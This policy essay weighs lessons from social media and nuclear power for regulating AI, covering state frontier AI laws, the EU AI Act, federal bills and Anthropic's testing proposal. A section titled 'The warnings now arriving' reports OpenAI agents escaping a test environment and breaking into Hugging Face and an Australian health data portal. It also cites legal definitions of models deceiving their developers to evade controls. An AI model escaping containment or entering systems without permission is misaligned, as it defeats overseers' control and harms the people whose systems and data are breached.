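In 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to act on AI before its risks became real. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quoted the remark in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* and argued that letting AI companies write their own rules would repeat the mistake. His *Governing the AI transition* (2026) compares social media platforms to polluters because they left the public to bear the loss of privacy, the misinformation and the effects on children. His September 2026 essay, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, calls for AI companies to make their decisions in the public interest.

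Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, warns in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that chatbot companies test their own products much as the platforms did. Each company runs the tests, decides what counts as harmful and publishes the results, and no outsider has to confirm them. Outside checks are also harder than they were with social media, because researchers can collect public posts but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli would prefer something like European food law, which defines what is safe and has officials take samples.

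There is no agreed way to measure whether a conversation with a chatbot leaves a lonely teenager worse off, whereas an inspector can measure the salmonella in a chicken. Governments would first have to pay for research on how to measure this harm, which they failed to do for social media.

Politicians often state the lesson of social media more strongly than the evidence allows. Semafor quotes Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, as saying that social media companies promised to change the world but did the opposite and "destroy[ed] a generation of kids." The largest experiments found a small average effect, although some people may suffer serious harm. A legislature that believes such claims may copy Australia's age limit for social media before anyone knows whether it works.

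Branch (2025), testifying to Congress for the consumer group Public Citizen, drew the same lesson from every major technological revolution "from railroads to pharmaceuticals to social media," a list that leaves out nuclear power.

### The case against early rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejected the social media lesson as hindsight in January 2025. Its paper *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* points out that people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer, so lawmakers twenty years ago could hardly have agreed on what to fix. Congress can't settle the details of even a privacy law it should have passed years ago. Laws can also backfire, as the sex trafficking law did.

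This is a good argument against rules that would have controlled what platforms published. It is a weaker argument against measures such as funding research or giving outsiders access to data, which lawmakers could have taken without agreeing on what a better internet would look like.

In their essay *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) write that calls to prevent speculative AI risks can look like the old calls to regulate nuclear reactors, which arguably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. They name Adam Thierer as a leading advocate of permissionless innovation for AI, under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

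They reply that nuclear technology also produced weapons. Someone who thinks the rules for reactors were too strict can still oppose letting private citizens buy atomic bombs. If AI becomes as important to armies as many analysts expect, governments will regulate it sooner or later, and they are likely to do it badly if they are unprepared.

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, is more worried about delay. In August he warned that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI," a reference to the offices where Americans wait for a driver's license (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

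Whether a queue forms depends on how many models need a test. Suppose an office can test 20 models a year. If companies submit 30, the backlog grows by 10 a year, and after three years a new model waits 18 months. If the rule covers only the few most powerful models, there may be no queue. The history of nuclear regulation suggests a different danger, that the office will keep adding tests and rarely remove one.

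Kahn answers that many industries do well under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. These examples show that regulation can coexist with competition, but not that it always does. American reactor makers were also regulated, and utilities stopped ordering from them.

### Building capacity first

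Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate while holding back on restrictions. Companies would report test results and incidents to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive information. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models themselves and help companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make a trained system work) from theft. The reporting could be very light. They estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

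The two lessons also support using legal definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed dollar threshold can become obsolete.

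The plan would supply the expertise and data that governments lacked in the early years of social media, without the detailed requirements that accumulated on reactors. Its case for spending is less careful. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5 percent chance of helping with such a large transition would justify the cost. Without a price on risk, this argument sets no limit on spending, the same problem ALARA had. They resist similar reasoning when advocates of precaution cite a small chance of extinction to justify restrictions. They could answer that wasted money does less harm than lost innovation, but that money could otherwise pay for vaccines.

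They also don't say what evidence should end the preparation and start the restrictions. They do recommend rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, which could fill the gap. For example, a law might require security checks for any model that passes a set test of hacking ability. It would be easier to agree on the test before a particular company's model was about to trigger the checks.

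Officials with new powers might use them too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. But after Fukushima, Germany's elected politicians closed the reactors, while its expert commission gave a calmer assessment.

### From disclosure to testing

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that disclosure was the right policy from 2023 to 2025, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary rules that a fixed list of requirements can become badly outdated. Amodei writes that minor requirements can end up taking 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

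Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. Under Anthropic's proposal, outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to the way the FAA regulates aircraft, and expects stricter measures later if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials."

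The essay argues for less caution about what AI produces. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Amodei fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. Agencies could decide now what evidence would let a computer simulation replace an animal test, so they don't keep requiring the test for years after it becomes unnecessary.

Amodei rightly treats timing and strictness as separate choices. But when a release needs approval, a frightened or overworked regulator can stop it by doing nothing. A deadline would reduce this danger by letting the company go ahead if testers had found no unacceptable risk within, say, 60 days. The comparison with aircraft also makes the tests seem more reliable than they are, because engineers know what makes a wing break, while methods for testing whether a model will escape control are still new.

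Anthropic could gain from such rules. Kahn reports that by August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Tests costing $10 million would take about 0.015 percent of that, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company with $100 million in revenue. Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. Brookings raised a similar objection to licenses in 2023, arguing that they would protect the companies that already hold them from competition.

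Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to favor smaller competitors, for example by supporting exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. That answers much of the charge, although a growing company would still face the full cost once it crossed the threshold. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for someone else to design the tests, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong.

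In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense. A hospital with secure computers and working backups is safer from an AI-assisted attack no matter who built the model, so resilience also helps against foreign and freely downloadable models, which a domestic licensing office can't control. It helps less where attackers have a large advantage, as Amodei thinks they may with biological weapons.

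### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover effectively every major frontier developer, because each has users in at least one of the three states.

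The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," and a code of practice describes what the model's developer should do.

| | Main duties begin | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yearly advice on updating definitions, from 2027 |
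| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Yearly report by a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Periodic reviews; the Commission can update some thresholds |

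The state laws are early and mild. According to California Assembly staff, the changes that softened SB 53 before it passed included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, with annual revenue of $65 billion, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European fine of three percent of annual revenue would be almost $2 billion for Anthropic, which is a much stronger incentive to comply.

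Illinois goes furthest of the three states by requiring a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and writes the safety plan, so an auditor can confirm that the company followed its plan even if the plan is weak.

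Reviews matter because the thresholds in these laws will become outdated. Suppose engineers learn to get the same performance from a third as much computing power each year. After two years, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using a ninth as many, and the state laws would not cover its model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and require further legislation. California's yearly review can recommend a new definition, but legislators still have to pass it.

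None of these laws sets an end date for its duties. That is a small risk for a duty to publish a safety plan, but it would be a larger one for a power to block releases, the kind of rule officials are most reluctant to give up.

Europe acted early but had trouble knowing what to regulate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models later. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The delay shows that Europe can correct a rule, but the mistake cost companies money if they had prepared for the original date.

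### American federal policy

Federal policy on AI has changed direction repeatedly. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Winter and Bullock objected that it would have eliminated state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The White House later proposed a framework that again asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the framework.

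In 2026 the government became more willing to intervene. Amodei says Trump's executive order, titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), moved incrementally toward a larger government role. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner called the retreat from light regulation "a textbook overcorrection." In October the administration turned to an accord with AI companies. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes the accord for letting the companies decide how far their own oversight goes.

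As of early December 2026, Congress had several AI bills before it and had passed none of them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes one that would set up pre-release tests for frontier models and voluntary incident reporting, and another that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports that a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state law only on frontier safety and catastrophic risk.

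Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complain in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that leaders have swung between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. The Obernolte and Trahan approach avoids the worst feature of the 2025 proposal because it would still let states regulate other uses of AI. Its value depends on whether the federal rule is at least as good as the state rules it replaces.

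### The warnings now arriving

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and tighter test environments.

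By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an agent entered an Australian health insurance data portal in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September.

The American state laws would probably not have required a report on either break-in, even if all three had been in force. They share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which covers:

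- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to produce that behavior

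On the published facts, neither break-in injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The last category might cover some escapes, but a company could argue that a hacking test without safeguards was designed to produce escapes. The 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to events outside these categories.

Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, but the crew at Three Mile Island had not heard that a similar valve had stuck open at another plant about 18 months earlier. States could require a report whenever an AI system leaves a test environment or enters someone else's computers without permission. Companies would have to file more reports, many about trivial events, but that burden would be small compared with the harm from a missed pattern.

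These warnings are more specific than the early ones about social media and depression, and much of the information comes from the company responsible. They show that agents can escape their controls and cause real damage. They are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because none of these events was close to one. They justify better reporting and containment now, but more research is needed before anyone uses them to support a general ban. OpenAI could stop publishing such cases, as the platforms stopped sharing data, unless a law requires it to continue.

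### Which precedent fits which use

AI has too many uses to resemble any one earlier technology. Some fit the lesson of social media, some fit that of nuclear power, and others fit neither.

| Use | Closest precedent | Why | What the precedent suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for children | Social media | Gradual harm, many users, data that only the company holds | Early but mild rules: outside research, audits and protective default settings |
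| Help with making biological weapons | Nuclear materials | One misuse could kill many people, and nobody can undo it | Early and strict rules limited to that danger |
| Agents that act on computers | Aviation | Failures often leave records that investigators can study | Reports of near misses and specific repairs |
| Discovering drugs | Drug approval | Large benefits, with a regulator already in place | Faster review, with stricter proof where a mistake would do more harm |
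| Routine office work | Ordinary software | Most of the harm is familiar and reversible | Existing law and liability |

Chatbots for children fit the social media precedent best, because they needed no approval and any damage to mental health would be gradual and hard to trace. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with parental controls, limits on romantic conversation and reminders to take breaks. It applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software classifies as under 18. Checking age this way is better than accepting a typed birthday, but outsiders need data to find out how often the software is wrong.

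Chatbots differ from social networks in two ways that make them easier to regulate than Facebook was. A teenager can change chatbots without persuading any friends to move, so users are less locked in. A chatbot also generates its own answers, which weakens the claim that Section 230 protects those answers as someone else's speech, though courts have not settled this. Advertising could reduce this advantage. Belli notes that ChatGPT already shows ads to some users, and people tell chatbots secrets that a social network would have had to guess. Restrictions on using those conversations for advertising would cost companies less now than after they come to depend on the income.

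The danger that an AI model will help someone build a weapon is more like the danger of enriched uranium than that of a power plant. Governments control enriched uranium because of what a few people could do with it. A reactor has a known owner, stays in one place and mostly threatens the people nearby, whereas a model's owner may be careful while one of its millions of users is not. A narrow rule, such as one against explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious, can be strict without doing much harm because it deprives very few people of anything useful.

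Even this comparison is loose. Enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can look for, whereas anyone can copy model weights as a computer file. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so a government has to act before release or rely on other defenses. A panelist quoted by Broadband Breakfast said that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models." The worst risks from AI also remain forecasts, while the world saw at Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does.

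In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against expecting nuclear history to supply a ready-made solution. She points out that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. States argued over where peaceful uses ended and dangerous ones began, and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. In the 1950s, the riskiest nuclear technology belonged to governments, whereas private companies now build most frontier AI.

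### Where both analogies fail

AI is changing faster than nuclear power or social media did. Facebook took more than four years to reach 145 million users, while ChatGPT passed 100 million in two months, according to Brookings. AI products also change quickly, whereas a 1970s reactor changed little between final design and opening. According to Amodei, AI could hardly write a sensible line of code four years ago, and it now writes most of the code at the big AI companies. An AI law can therefore become obsolete soon after it passes, as the 1992 law on digital audio tape mostly did.

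This speed is a reason to act early and to avoid writing detailed requirements. It favors laws that specify what a company must achieve and let an agency adjust the tests, somewhat like the speed limits that economists have proposed for new technologies. Such an agency needs staff who can keep up with the technology, and American and European governments struggle to hire them. Winter and Bullock note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart.

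AI is also more general than either precedent. A reactor makes electricity, but the same AI model can help a doctor read a scan, a student cheat and a criminal write a convincing scam. One rule for all of these uses would be too strict for some and too weak for others. Regulating each use separately avoids much of that problem, and existing agencies know about medicine, lending and aviation. But this approach doesn't work for abilities that are dangerous wherever they appear. A medical device regulator is the wrong agency to handle a model that can design a biological weapon, so governments also need a few rules for the models themselves.

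International rivalry also matters more for AI than it did for nuclear power or social media. An extra year of licensing for an American reactor did not give another country a military advantage, and Europe could regulate Facebook without making Europeans less safe. A country that slows its AI development might end up weaker than a rival that does not. Winter and Bullock add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger at all if authoritarian states continued the research.

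The strength of this argument depends on the rule. If an American company is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, a two-week test uses up about a twelfth of its lead, while a two-year licensing process uses up all of it. Some rules help a country compete, especially those that stop a rival from stealing model weights. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. The two governments also share some interests, since a pathogen designed with AI could spread across borders. In August, Fortune reported that the Trump administration planned to host Chinese President Xi Jinping in September for a summit on AI risk and safety.
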